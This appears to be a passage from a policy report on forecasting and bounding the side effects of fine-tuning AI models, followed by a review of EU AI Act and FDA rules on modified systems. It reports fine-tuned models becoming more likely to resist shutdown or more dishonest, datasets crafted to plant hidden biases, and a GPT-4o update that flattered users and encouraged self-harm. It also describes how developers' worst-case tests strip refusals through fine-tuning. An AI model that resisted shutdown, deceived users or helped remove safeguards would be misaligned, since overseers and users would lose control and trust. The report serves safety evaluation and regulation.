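The second figure slightly overstates the AI model's skill. About 67% of the 64 datasets made the fine-tuned model more likely to resist shutdown, so always giving that answer would have been more accurate than the researchers' predictions, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave it often. But under the stricter scoring, which counted only the intended behaviour, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 57% of the time, compared with 21% for the researchers and 12.5% for random guessing.

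These results mean that reading the data is not a reliable safety check, whether a person or a current AI model does it. The one-fifth figure does not apply to fine-tuning in general, because Ye and colleagues searched for datasets that would fool a reader. Many of the effects were also modest, and some disappeared when the team repeated the training. An attacker could use the same kind of search to produce harmful datasets that look innocent.

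### A forecaster trained on past fine-tunes

A forecaster can do better if it also learns from earlier cases. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and recorded which of 16 types of failure, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), became more common. This gave them more than 5,000 forecasting questions. The hospital supplier might similarly ask whether training on its old letters would make the model more deceptive.

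In each case, the researchers gave the model 200 multiple-choice questions per type of failure, both before and after training. Each question had one bad answer. They counted a failure as having emerged if the model chose bad answers significantly more often after training, and if the increase was larger than after harmless fine-tuning.

Their system makes a forecast in five steps, all before the training takes place:

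1. It looks up how often this type of failure emerged in earlier fine-tunes of other models. Call this base rate *α*.
2. GPT-5 searches the dataset and writes a short report on any bad patterns in it. A language model then uses the report to score how consistently the data push towards the failure in question. The average of five such scores is *γ*.
3. The system does the same for the other types of failure and keeps the highest score, *B*. It does this because narrow training often causes broad misbehaviour, so data that strongly encourage flattery may also make a model more deceptive.
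4. It gives the original model the 200 questions and records how often it already chooses the bad answer. This is *b*.
5. It combines the four numbers into a probability, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *w*₀ + *w*₁*α* + *w*₂*γ* + *w*₃*B* + *w*₄*b*.

The last step is a logistic regression. Chen and colleagues fitted the weights *w*₀ to *w*₄ to past cases from twelve weaker models, then tested the system on five stronger ones, with datasets not used in the fitting. In practice, the system's assessment of a dataset depends almost entirely on *B*.

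Given one test case where the failure emerged and one where it did not, the system gave the first a higher probability about 80% of the time (an AUROC of 0.801, where 0.5 is chance). Leading AI models that simply read 100 examples and gave a probability scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models asked to forecast how training would affect them did slightly worse than chance. The system's probabilities were also fairly accurate, with a Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome) of 0.134. Failures emerged in about 22% of the test cases, so forecasting 22% every time would have scored about 0.17.

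That is real progress, but it would not let a developer approve or reject individual customers with much confidence. On a test set with equal numbers of both outcomes, the system was right 69.7% of the time. If it is equally good at recognising harmful and harmless fine-tunes, and 22% of fine-tunes are harmful, it would miss about three in ten of the harmful ones, and only about four in ten of those it flagged would be harmful.

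The test was also easier than real life in some ways. All the datasets were small, most contained bad examples that the team had written or inserted, and the system had to be told which failure to look for. Choosing a bad answer from a list is also different from behaving badly in conversation. When the team used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a public set of conversations that had passed OpenAI's fine-tuning filter, the resulting models did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in longer simulated conversations was too small to be sure of.

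### Forecasts from inside the model

Other methods use the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) run every training example through the original model and average the activations. They then ask the model test questions and add that average, multiplied by a number they choose, to its activations as it answers. This is meant to make the model behave a little as if it had already been trained on the data.

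They tried this on data that looked unrelated to any preference but had been designed to make a model favour pandas, the UK, Ronald Reagan or New York City. Searching for keywords and asking GPT-4o to look for hidden bias both found nothing. For Qwen3-14B, their own method gave these forecasts of how often the model would name each favourite:

| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
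|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts are good. The third has the right direction but badly underestimates the size of the change, and the fourth has the wrong direction. The team tried a range of strengths and reported the best result, so these were not blind forecasts. A developer that did not yet know the outcome could not have chosen the strength this way. In one test, with averages taken from four training examples, the forecast for Reagan was 17.6% at strength 2 and zero at strength 3.

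In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a related method, *persona vectors*. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy, so a developer can check whether training data produce activations in that direction. Ye and colleagues list persona vectors among the methods for screening data before training.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues give each training example a risk score based on how it would change the weights in a single training step. They measure how far that change points in the "danger" direction they had found and how far in a "safety" direction, subtract the second from the first, and add up the results across the network. They report that the scores carry over between models of different sizes and designs. A supplier could use them to find and remove its riskiest examples, but ranking examples does not show how often the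 finished model will comply with a harmful request.

A developer that has the fine-tuning data can instead train the model and test it, which is much simpler than any of these methods. Wang, Xu and colleagues needed about 7.5 minutes for a forecast with Qwen3-14B, while the actual fine-tuning took between 28 and 42 minutes. The time saved hardly matters for one customer, but it matters more with thousands of customers or very large models. Either way, the developer has to know which behaviours to test for.

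### Detection after training, and who holds the data

Some methods look for side effects in the finished model without a list of behaviours to test. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe their method in *Reviving Your MNEME* as prediction, but it compares a model before and after modification. They pass the same general text through both versions and train a separate network to find patterns in the activations. A language model then describes in words each pattern that has become stronger or weaker. A description such as "religious texts" would suggest that the model's handling of religion has changed.

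After the team removed knowledge about weapons from models, the method identified which other school and university subjects the models had become worse at, with an accuracy above 90%. It did less well with emergent misalignment, the side effect that most needs detecting. Kassem and colleagues give its accuracy there as 50% in their introduction and 68.2% in their table of results, where random guessing scores 49.7%. If the lower figure is correct, the method is about as accurate as guessing.

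Its advantage is that it does not need the training data. This matters because upstream and downstream developers hold different things:

| Method | When | What it needs | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Before training | The dataset, and answers from the original model | The downstream developer; also the upstream developer if it hosts the fine-tuning |
| Wang, Xu and colleagues | Before training | The dataset and the model's activations | The downstream developer for open-weight models; the upstream developer for hosted ones |
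| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | Before training | The dataset and the model's weights | The same |
| Kassem and colleagues | After training | The weights of both versions | Anyone, if both versions are public |

Seth and colleagues conclude that whoever did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to measure the damage, which is true of open-weight models. But with hosted fine-tuning, the upstream developer holds the weights of both versions and could use any of the four methods, while the customer could use only the first. Neither would necessarily find a hidden link like the one Hahm and colleagues planted, because finding it may require searching the original training documents.

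### From small models to frontier models

Most of these experiments used small models, because researchers outside the big companies can afford to train them thousands of times. Ye and colleagues searched for datasets using a model with 1.7 billion weights, then tried them on five others with up to 14 billion. In 72% of cases, the side effect appeared in all five. This suggests that side effects depend largely on the data, so experiments on a small model may help forecast them for a large one. But the share was only 53% among the datasets that all three AI judges had got wrong, so small models are less reliable for predicting surprising effects than obvious ones.

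Larger models may also be more vulnerable. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, misalignment increased with size (a correlation of 0.67), and only models with more than 200 billion weights became misaligned both times. If this holds generally, a developer that tested small models would underestimate the danger. But Domingues and colleagues found no clear link with size. Chen and colleagues offer the best evidence that forecasts can carry over to stronger models, since their five test models included GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Both are large, but they date from 2025 and are much less capable than the models companies sell now.

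Ye and colleagues, citing Anthropic's own documentation, report that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7, a recent leading model, on a dataset meant to teach business skills, and that the dataset made the model more dishonest. Anthropic discovered this only after releasing the model, even though it had complete access to the data and weights, and a large safety team. Any upstream developer has less to work with when a customer fine-tunes a copy elsewhere. One case is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

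Prediction by kind is the most advanced of the four senses of prediction. Developers now have reason to expect that fine-tuning may weaken refusals or cause broad misalignment, although researchers discovered both effects by surprise and may well discover others. Prediction by case has improved from guesswork to better than chance for failures that developers can name in advance.

Predicting rates may be closer to practical use. The probabilities from Chen and colleagues' system differed from the observed frequencies by about 5 percentage points on average. A developer that hosts fine-tuning might use such a system to estimate how many of its customers' models will go wrong, if the customers' data resemble the system's training data. None of these methods gives an upper limit on the harm fine-tuning could do, because they estimate the effects of particular datasets and someone can always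 choose a worse one.

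## Whether developers can set an upper limit on the risk instead

If a developer can show that no modification would make its model too dangerous, it does not have to predict what each one will do. Such a limit would answer much of the argument that downstream developers are too many and too varied to track. If even a skilled and well-funded attacker cannot train a model to help with a biological weapon, the developer need not worry that a hobbyist will do so by accident.

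An upper limit on the risk has to assume a budget for whoever modifies the model, because someone with unlimited money could train a new one from scratch. Suppose a model becomes too dangerous once it scores *L* on a test of some harmful skill. The developer tries to make the model as dangerous as it can within the budget, and the best version it produces scores *S*. This proves that a modified model can reach *S*, but not that none can score higher. The developer therefore needs a margin *m* for what it missed and for what others will invent later, and it should release the model only if *S* + *m* < *L*.

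Such a bound covers only the skill the developer tested. It would not cover a model omitting an allergy from a patient's discharge letter, since that mistake requires no dangerous skill.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI made the best-documented attempt to set such a limit before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to find out whether an attacker could raise it to the level that OpenAI's safety policy calls "High". In biology, a High model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

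OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they trained gpt-oss to stop refusing harmful requests. They then trained it further on biology problems and hacking exercises, using OpenAI's most effective methods. OpenAI did not release the resulting versions.

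They compared the modified gpt-oss with OpenAI's o3, a hosted model that the company had already judged to be below High, and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. If the modified gpt-oss scored below o3, it was presumably also below High. If it scored about the same as the open-weight models, it would give an attacker little that was not already available.

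Refusals fell to almost zero. The modified model beat o3 by one point on one of the team's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, helped run four more tests. On these, the model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from browsing.

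The hacking results were weaker. Training on 264 practice challenges raised the score on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error, and every model failed every exercise on a simulated computer network unless it received hints. But the team estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it had 367 attempts at each. That many attempts might be practical for an attacker searching published code for flaws, but not for one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

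OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates how much risk gpt-oss added, because the team did not fine-tune those models in the same way. But showing that a release adds little risk does not set an upper limit on the total. If each of ten releases scored three points higher than the best open model before it, each would look harmless on this measure, but together they would raise the level by thirty points. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

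### What the outside reviewers found

METR (2025), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's methods before the release. It made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI counts nine as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. METR considers five of the six urgent recommendations implemented and the sixth, a request for clear criteria for High, only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them or the reasoning behind them.

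In the notation above, outsiders know roughly what *S* is but not *L*. The gap between them may be small. As METR points out, o3 had already outscored human experts on three of four biology tests, so much of the argument depended on the fourth, which tested finding errors in laboratory protocols. In July 2025, a month before the release, OpenAI had begun to treat another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

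The review was also narrow. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. A non-disclosure agreement gave OpenAI approval over METR's published account, although METR says this did not alter its conclusions.

### Later worst-case studies

Few other developers have published anything similar. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. Their review, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, has co-authors on the staff of the UK's AI Security Institute.

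*A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes another such assessment, by Thinking Machines of its Inkling models. The company ran its own evaluations, gave four outside organisations early access and carried out a fine-tuning study to find the models' worst-case capabilities. One of the four, FAR.AI, tested the models for help with weapons and cyberattacks. Thinking Machines concluded that releasing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. This is again a judgement about added risk, but the company acknowledges that such a finding is not sufficient and says it also considered whether Inkling made harmful capabilities easier to use.

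Researchers have not agreed on how to do these studies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says it is still unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously when attackers can alter the model. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* invites proposals on how quickly safeguards weaken as an attacker uses more time, data or effort. A developer would need to know this to state how much time, data or effort an attacker could use before its upper limit on risk no longer holds.

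### Who will modify the model, and with what budget

A worst-case study is limited by the skill of the people who play the attacker. OpenAI was a strong tester for gpt-oss because few attackers in 2025 could have trained a model better than OpenAI. A small company or university that releases a model is in a weaker position, because some downstream developers may know more about fine-tuning than it does.

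The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, distinguishes four groups: ordinary users, who don't change the weights; skilled developers with a single machine; professional teams; and organisations with resources comparable to the original developer's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards. But Tse and colleagues point out that users need neither if a better-resourced group removes the safeguards and publishes the result. An upper limit on the risk must therefore assume the budget of the richest group willing to share its work, rather than the typical user's.

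OpenAI's budget leaves out some of these groups. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate research and publishes the new weights for others to build on. OpenAI's definition of the attacker excludes this case.

A fixed budget also buys more computing over time. If the price of computing halved every two years, a project that cost $4 million at release would cost $1 million four years later, and an attacker with a million dollars could then afford it.

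### Techniques that arrive after the test

The margin *m* also has to allow for techniques that did not exist when the developer ran its tests. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated how much past techniques had improved models, using a measure they call the *compute-equivalent gain*. If a model trained with *C* arithmetic operations reaches a certain score with a technique, and training a model to reach the same score without it would take an estimated *C*′ operations, the gain is *C*′/*C*. If a technique has a gain of 20, a model trained with 10^25 operations performs, with that technique, like one trained with 2 × 10^26.

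Toolformer, for example, was a model with 6.7 billion weights that its developers taught to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outperformed GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3's training had taken about 20 times as many operations. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools used about 0.1% as much compute as the model's original training.

| Technique | Gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each answer |
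|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching the model to use tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 on several benchmarks | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking it to reason step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times higher |
| Scaffolding that lets it explore several approaches | More than 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times higher |
| Generating 100 answers and choosing the best with a second model | More than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times higher |

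These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues calculated them from other researchers' published results, and those researchers may have chosen benchmarks that suited their techniques. Where extra training barely improves a score, even a modest improvement looks like an enormous gain, and for one mathematics benchmark they calculated a gain of 1.2 million. Many of the gains are also narrow. A calculator, for example, only helps with arithmetic. Developers also can't simply multiply the gains to find their combined effect. Two techniques with gains of 5 and 20 would give 100 if they were independent, but Davidson and colleagues suspect the combined effect on a single task is usually much smaller.

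The figures also come from models that mostly lacked these techniques. Developers now train models to reason step by step and use tools before releasing them, so a downstream developer gains less by adding these abilities again. That may be why OpenAI's team improved gpt-oss so little in cybersecurity. Besides the main training, they tried several other approaches, such as letting the model choose among several possible next steps, and none added more than four percentage points. However, Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Muennighoff and colleagues in which a little fine-tuning and longer reasoning raised a model well above its advertised performance.

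New techniques may be especially likely to improve on OpenAI's hacking results. The model usually failed because it managed its time badly, mishandled its tools or abandoned promising approaches, rather than because it knew too little about security. Better scaffolding might correct these faults. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffolding was simple and that other researchers had improved performance by having a model delegate tasks to several copies of itself.

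### How large a safety buffer would have to be

Davidson and colleagues recommend treating any measurement of dangerous capabilities as a lower bound and adding a *safety buffer* (the *m* in the formula above). The developer acts, for instance by restricting access, before the model reaches a dangerous level.

Suppose experts agree that a model would be dangerous in some field if it performed like an unmodified model trained with 10^27 operations. The strongest version the developer's testers can produce performs like a model trained with 10^26. The developer expects new techniques to add at most a twentyfold gain while people are using the model. The model could then perform like one trained with 2 × 10^27 operations, which is over the limit. For an open-weight release to be safe, the testers' strongest version would have to perform like a model trained with no more than 10^27 / 20, or 5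 × 10^25, operations.

A developer that hosts the same model can use a smaller buffer. If it repeats the tests every six months and expects at most a threefold gain in that time, the model will stay below the equivalent of 3 × 10^26 operations until the next test. The developer can then tighten its restrictions if necessary. An open-weight developer cannot do this after release, so its buffer must last as long as the model is useful to an attacker.

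No expert can yet say how many training operations would make a model dangerous, and gains on mathematics or programming tests may not carry over to biology. In practice, developers build the safety buffer into their tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy, as Davidson and colleagues describe it, counted a dangerous task as passed even if the model succeeded only 10% of the time, and treated the threshold as met once the model passed half the tasks. Tse and colleagues similarly want lower thresholds for open-weight models, but they rely on an overall judgement that includes how well society could withstand the harm.

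### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

A developer can try to make the model itself less dangerous instead of leaving a wider margin. Fine-tuning removes refusals easily because the dangerous knowledge is still in the weights. If the developer filters dangerous material out of the original training data, an attacker has to teach the model that material, which requires suitable data and some expertise.

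Casper and colleagues report promising results from a 2025 study by O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of a model's training data. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. The trained model withstood thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. However, the filter also discarded many harmless documents. Tse and colleagues consider filtering one of the most durable defences available and cite studies that found no loss of performance on unrelated tasks.

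OpenAI had less success with a milder measure. It roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, then compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general abilities but was trained on the full amount. After OpenAI trained both to stop refusing requests, the two models did about equally well in biology. This is compatible with the result from O'Brien and colleagues, because half of the biology text may still be enough for a model to learn the subject.

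According to Casper and colleagues, filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific field. It has done little to prevent general tendencies, such as toxic language, or to remove some narrower scientific topics. They are also unsure whether it can work in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

Retrieval can undo some of the benefit of filtering. The model that O'Brien and colleagues trained could still answer questions about biological threats when they gave it a textbook or paper containing the answer. A downstream developer may therefore restore what the filtering removed by connecting such a model to a document store, without changing its weights. It is unclear how much a model with no background in a field can do with such documents, or whether it could find the right ones by itself. Human novices search less well than experts, but Casper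 and colleagues know of no test of whether the same is true of large models.

### Weights that resist change

Other methods are meant to make a finished model hard to alter. Some train it to forget dangerous knowledge, which is called *unlearning*, while others simulate attacks during training so that the model's safeguards survive them. The inventors of these methods often report that the protection withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other researchers attack the same methods, even the best withstand only several hundred fine-tuning steps, as far as Casper and colleagues know. Tse and colleagues mention unlearning methods that failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples, which suggests that the knowledge was hidden rather than removed. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

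Even the safeguards with better results may not hinder attackers much. Casper and colleagues say that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, far less than the million dollars in OpenAI's scenario. They also say that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the attack more expensive. For a well-funded attacker, getting good data may be a bigger obstacle than getting computing power, though nobody knows by how much.

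### When the bound turns out to be wrong

A developer that hosts its model can restrict modifications instead of predicting all their risks, since it then needs an upper limit on risk only for the changes it still allows. Customers may evade the restrictions, but the developer can fix the loophole once it finds out. Williams and colleagues warn that rules requiring such restrictions could make upstream developers overly cautious and stifle innovation.

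In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that Casper and colleagues say people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that developers may learn that an open-weight model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after somebody has misused it.

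Some developers now host a model for a while before they publish its weights. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then opened access more widely, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. In November 2026, Thinking Machines offered Inkling 2 Small as a hosted service and promised to publish the weights the following week, once outside testing was complete (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026).

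The hosted period gives the developer time to find mistakes while it can still correct them. However, a week or a few months of use will not reveal techniques that people invent a year later, and anyone planning to misuse the model can wait for the weights. If the bound fails after the weights are released, Tse and colleagues expect the response to come from the rest of society. For a biological threat, companies that make DNA to order could check each sequence before shipping it.

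## How the law separates planned changes from substantial modifications

Developers cannot predict what every modification will do, so legislators have to decide which changes need a new safety check. Under the EU's AI Act, a company assesses an AI system for a sensitive use before selling it, and can list the changes it expects to make later. If a later change is not on that list, the modified system may legally count as a new one that must be assessed again.

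These rules cover *high-risk* systems. Some systems are high-risk because their purpose falls in one of eight areas, such as employment, education or law enforcement. Others are products, or safety components of products, that an outside body must check under EU safety law, as with many medical devices. The *provider* is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. It must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The *conformity assessment* is the check that it has met them. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses the system.

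### What counts as "foreseen or planned"

Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification. The current wording is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text. A change to a system already on the market is substantial if it meets two conditions:

1. It was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment".
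2. It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

A change that affects compliance is therefore not substantial if the provider foresaw it in the assessment. The provider must still keep the system compliant but does not have to repeat the whole assessment.

"Foreseen" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. If a provider's assessment doesn't mention that its recruitment product will get a newer language model, that change is unforeseen under Article 3(23), even if everyone in the industry expects it within a year. Elsewhere the Act applies a more objective standard. Its definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for example, depends on how people and other systems could reasonably be expected to behave, regardless of what the provider wrote down.

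The definition does not specify how precisely the assessment must describe a change. A provider might write "we may replace the language model", or might name the new model and the tests that model must pass. The definition also refers only to foreseeing the change, not its effects.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper by Daniel Schnurr for a Brussels think tank, shows how hard the line can be to draw. In one of its examples, a retailer buys a system that its provider has assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, gives it their attendance and performance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Unless the original assessment anticipated these changes, they are probably substantial. Four smaller changes are less clear:

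| Change | What stays the same | What may shift |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the system for all its vacancies | The data and functions | The range of people affected |
| It retrains the system on the last twelve months of applications | The kind of data | Accuracy for different demographic groups |
| It adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off in the vendor's settings menu | The code and training data | Who reaches the shortlist |
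| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version | The purpose | Accuracy, by a significant amount |

### Systems that keep learning

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if nobody sells the modified version and the current deployer keeps using it. The article makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after their release. These systems change automatically and might otherwise need a new assessment every week.

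To use the exception, the provider must have determined the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page, which reproduces the Act's explanation of the rule, adds that the provider must have assessed the changes.

This is stricter than Article 3(23) in one respect, because the provider must determine in advance the changes to the system "and its performance". Suppose a system learns to spot hospital patients who are getting worse, and the provider states in the documentation that it will detect between 90% and 95% of them. An update that brings the rate to 93% is within the plan, but one that lowers it to 88% is not. CERRE likewise concludes that changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. The provider has to set limits on the effects, but it can enforce them by testing each update and blocking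 any that would breach them.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

Article 25 determines who has to do the new assessment. Another company takes over the provider's duties in any of three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

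The third situation matters most for products built on foundation models, and it can arise without any change to a model's weights. In another of CERRE's examples, a company uses an API to send CVs and a carefully written prompt to a general-purpose assistant, which returns a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the assistant a new purpose. The outcome is less clear if an employer gives the same assistant to all its staff and some people in personnel begin using it to compare candidates. Nobody decided to build a recruitment tool, and there is no conformity assessment of the assistant to compare the new use with.

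The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the European Union's AI Act in July, requires the original provider to supply adequate technical documentation, disclose "known limitations and failure modes", and give targeted access for testing. The original provider only has to disclose failures it already knows about, so it does not have to forecast how the modified system will fail.

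The duty to help does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. CERRE points out that the Act does not appear to require the modifier to report a modification, so the original provider may never learn of it.

### The Blue Guide's three criteria

The idea of a substantial modification comes from EU product law, which has long had to deal with people who alter machines. The Commission explains that law in its *Blue Guide*, last revised in 2022. As CERRE summarises the guide, a modified product counts as new if it meets three criteria:

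1. Its original performance, purpose or type has changed, and the initial risk assessment did not foresee this.
2. The nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased.
3. Somebody makes the product available or, where relevant, puts it into service.

A bakery that replaces the worn blade of its bread slicer with an identical one is doing maintenance. If it installs a motor twice as fast, the guard may no longer protect the operator's fingers, and the slicer may count as a new product. Under the guide, a software update can likewise be maintenance as long as it does not affect compliance. If a change does require a new assessment, the manufacturer does not have to repeat tests on parts that the change did not affect.

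The second criterion is easier to apply to a bread slicer than to a language model. An engineer can check whether the slicer's guard still covers the blade. Because fine-tuning can have side effects, a recruitment company that trains a model on new CVs may not know whether the risk has increased.

### Dates and missing guidance

Companies do not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them by sixteen months for systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, and by a year for those in regulated products. The requirements will now apply to the first group from 2 December 2027 and to the second from 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. By October, the European standards bodies had published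 one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

The Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification but had not published them when CERRE's paper came out in June 2026. The draft guidelines that the Commission released in May cover only whether a system is high-risk (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). CERRE wants the promised guidelines to list changes that do and do not count as substantial, like the lists that already exist for medical software. The Commission could also draw on the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products that defines substantial modification almost identically. Under the Commission's draft guidance on that law, whether an update counts depends on whether it creates new ways to attack the product, or makes a known risk more likely or more serious.

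### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

A different test applies to anyone who modifies a general-purpose model rather than a system built on one. Since August 2025, Chapter V of the Act has required providers of such models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act does not specify when fine-tuning a model makes someone the provider of a new one, so the Commission issued guidelines on this in July 2025.

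Under those guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, explains that the Commission's main indicator of such a change is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

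Suppose a developer trains a model with 27 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token:

6 × (2.7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 2.4 × 10^24 operations

The threshold is a third of the compute used for the original training, or about 8 × 10^23 operations. A hospital supplier fine-tunes the model on 5,000 discharge letters of 1,000 tokens each, going through them three times. Training on these 15 million tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^18 operations, or one millionth of the original training. To reach the threshold, the supplier would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, or five billion letters of that length.

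Almost no fine-tuning uses enough compute to come near this threshold, yet Ye and colleagues changed a model's behaviour with datasets of about 150 questions and answers. Conversely, a company that used half the original compute to teach a model Finnish would probably become a provider, even if the model became no more dangerous.

Compute is a practical measure because developers can calculate it before training begins. A very low threshold would require thousands of hobbyists to complete the paperwork of a model provider. The threshold is only an indicator, so a modification below it can still count if it changes the model significantly. But the Commission's wording covers some dangers more clearly than others. A model that becomes dishonest after fine-tuning may be no more general or capable than before, and it is unclear whether its dishonesty would amount to a change in systemic risk.

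Orrick identifies two further gaps in the guidelines. They do not specify whether the compute used in successive modifications is added together, so a company that fine-tunes a model four times, with 10% of the original compute each time, cannot be sure whether it has crossed the threshold. They also do not specify who must keep a model's documentation up to date after a modification below the threshold. Orrick infers that the duty stays with the original provider. However, the Act does not require modifiers to tell that provider what they have done, so Orrick advises providers to require reports by contract. A provider of an open-weight model is less free to do this, because it can lose its exemption from some of the Act's duties if its licence restricts how people use or modify the model.

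### Change control plans in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more detailed system for planned changes. Congress wrote it into law in 2022. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the changes in the plan without applying again. The agency's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts:

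- **A description of the modifications.** The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make, and states whether each will happen automatically or by hand and whether it will reach every device or only some.
- **A modification protocol.** This sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It includes the pass marks that an update must reach.
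- **An impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and considers how the changes will affect one another.

Suppose a device detects signs of stroke in brain scans. A plan could allow the manufacturer to retrain it for a new brand of scanner if it still detects at least 90% of strokes in 1,000 scans from that brand. The plan could not extend the device to detecting tumours, because a plan cannot take a device outside its intended use. A plan also cannot cover changes too vague to test, such as "general improvements to the algorithm". A significant change outside the plan needs a new application.

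A manufacturer with such a plan has to choose a good test in advance and hold back any update that fails, rather than predict what each update will do. This requires far less foresight, but the test will find only the problems it was designed to find. Anthropic's tests, for instance, missed the dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7.

### The incentive to draft broadly

Under the AI Act, a provider can avoid repeated conformity assessments by describing future changes as broadly as possible in the first one. CERRE calls this a strategic choice, and the provider has considerable freedom in making it. For most systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, including those used in recruitment and education, the provider carries out the assessment itself, without an outside body. It also defines the system's intended purpose through its own instructions, sales materials and technical documents.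 An FDA plan, by contrast, has no effect until the agency authorises it.

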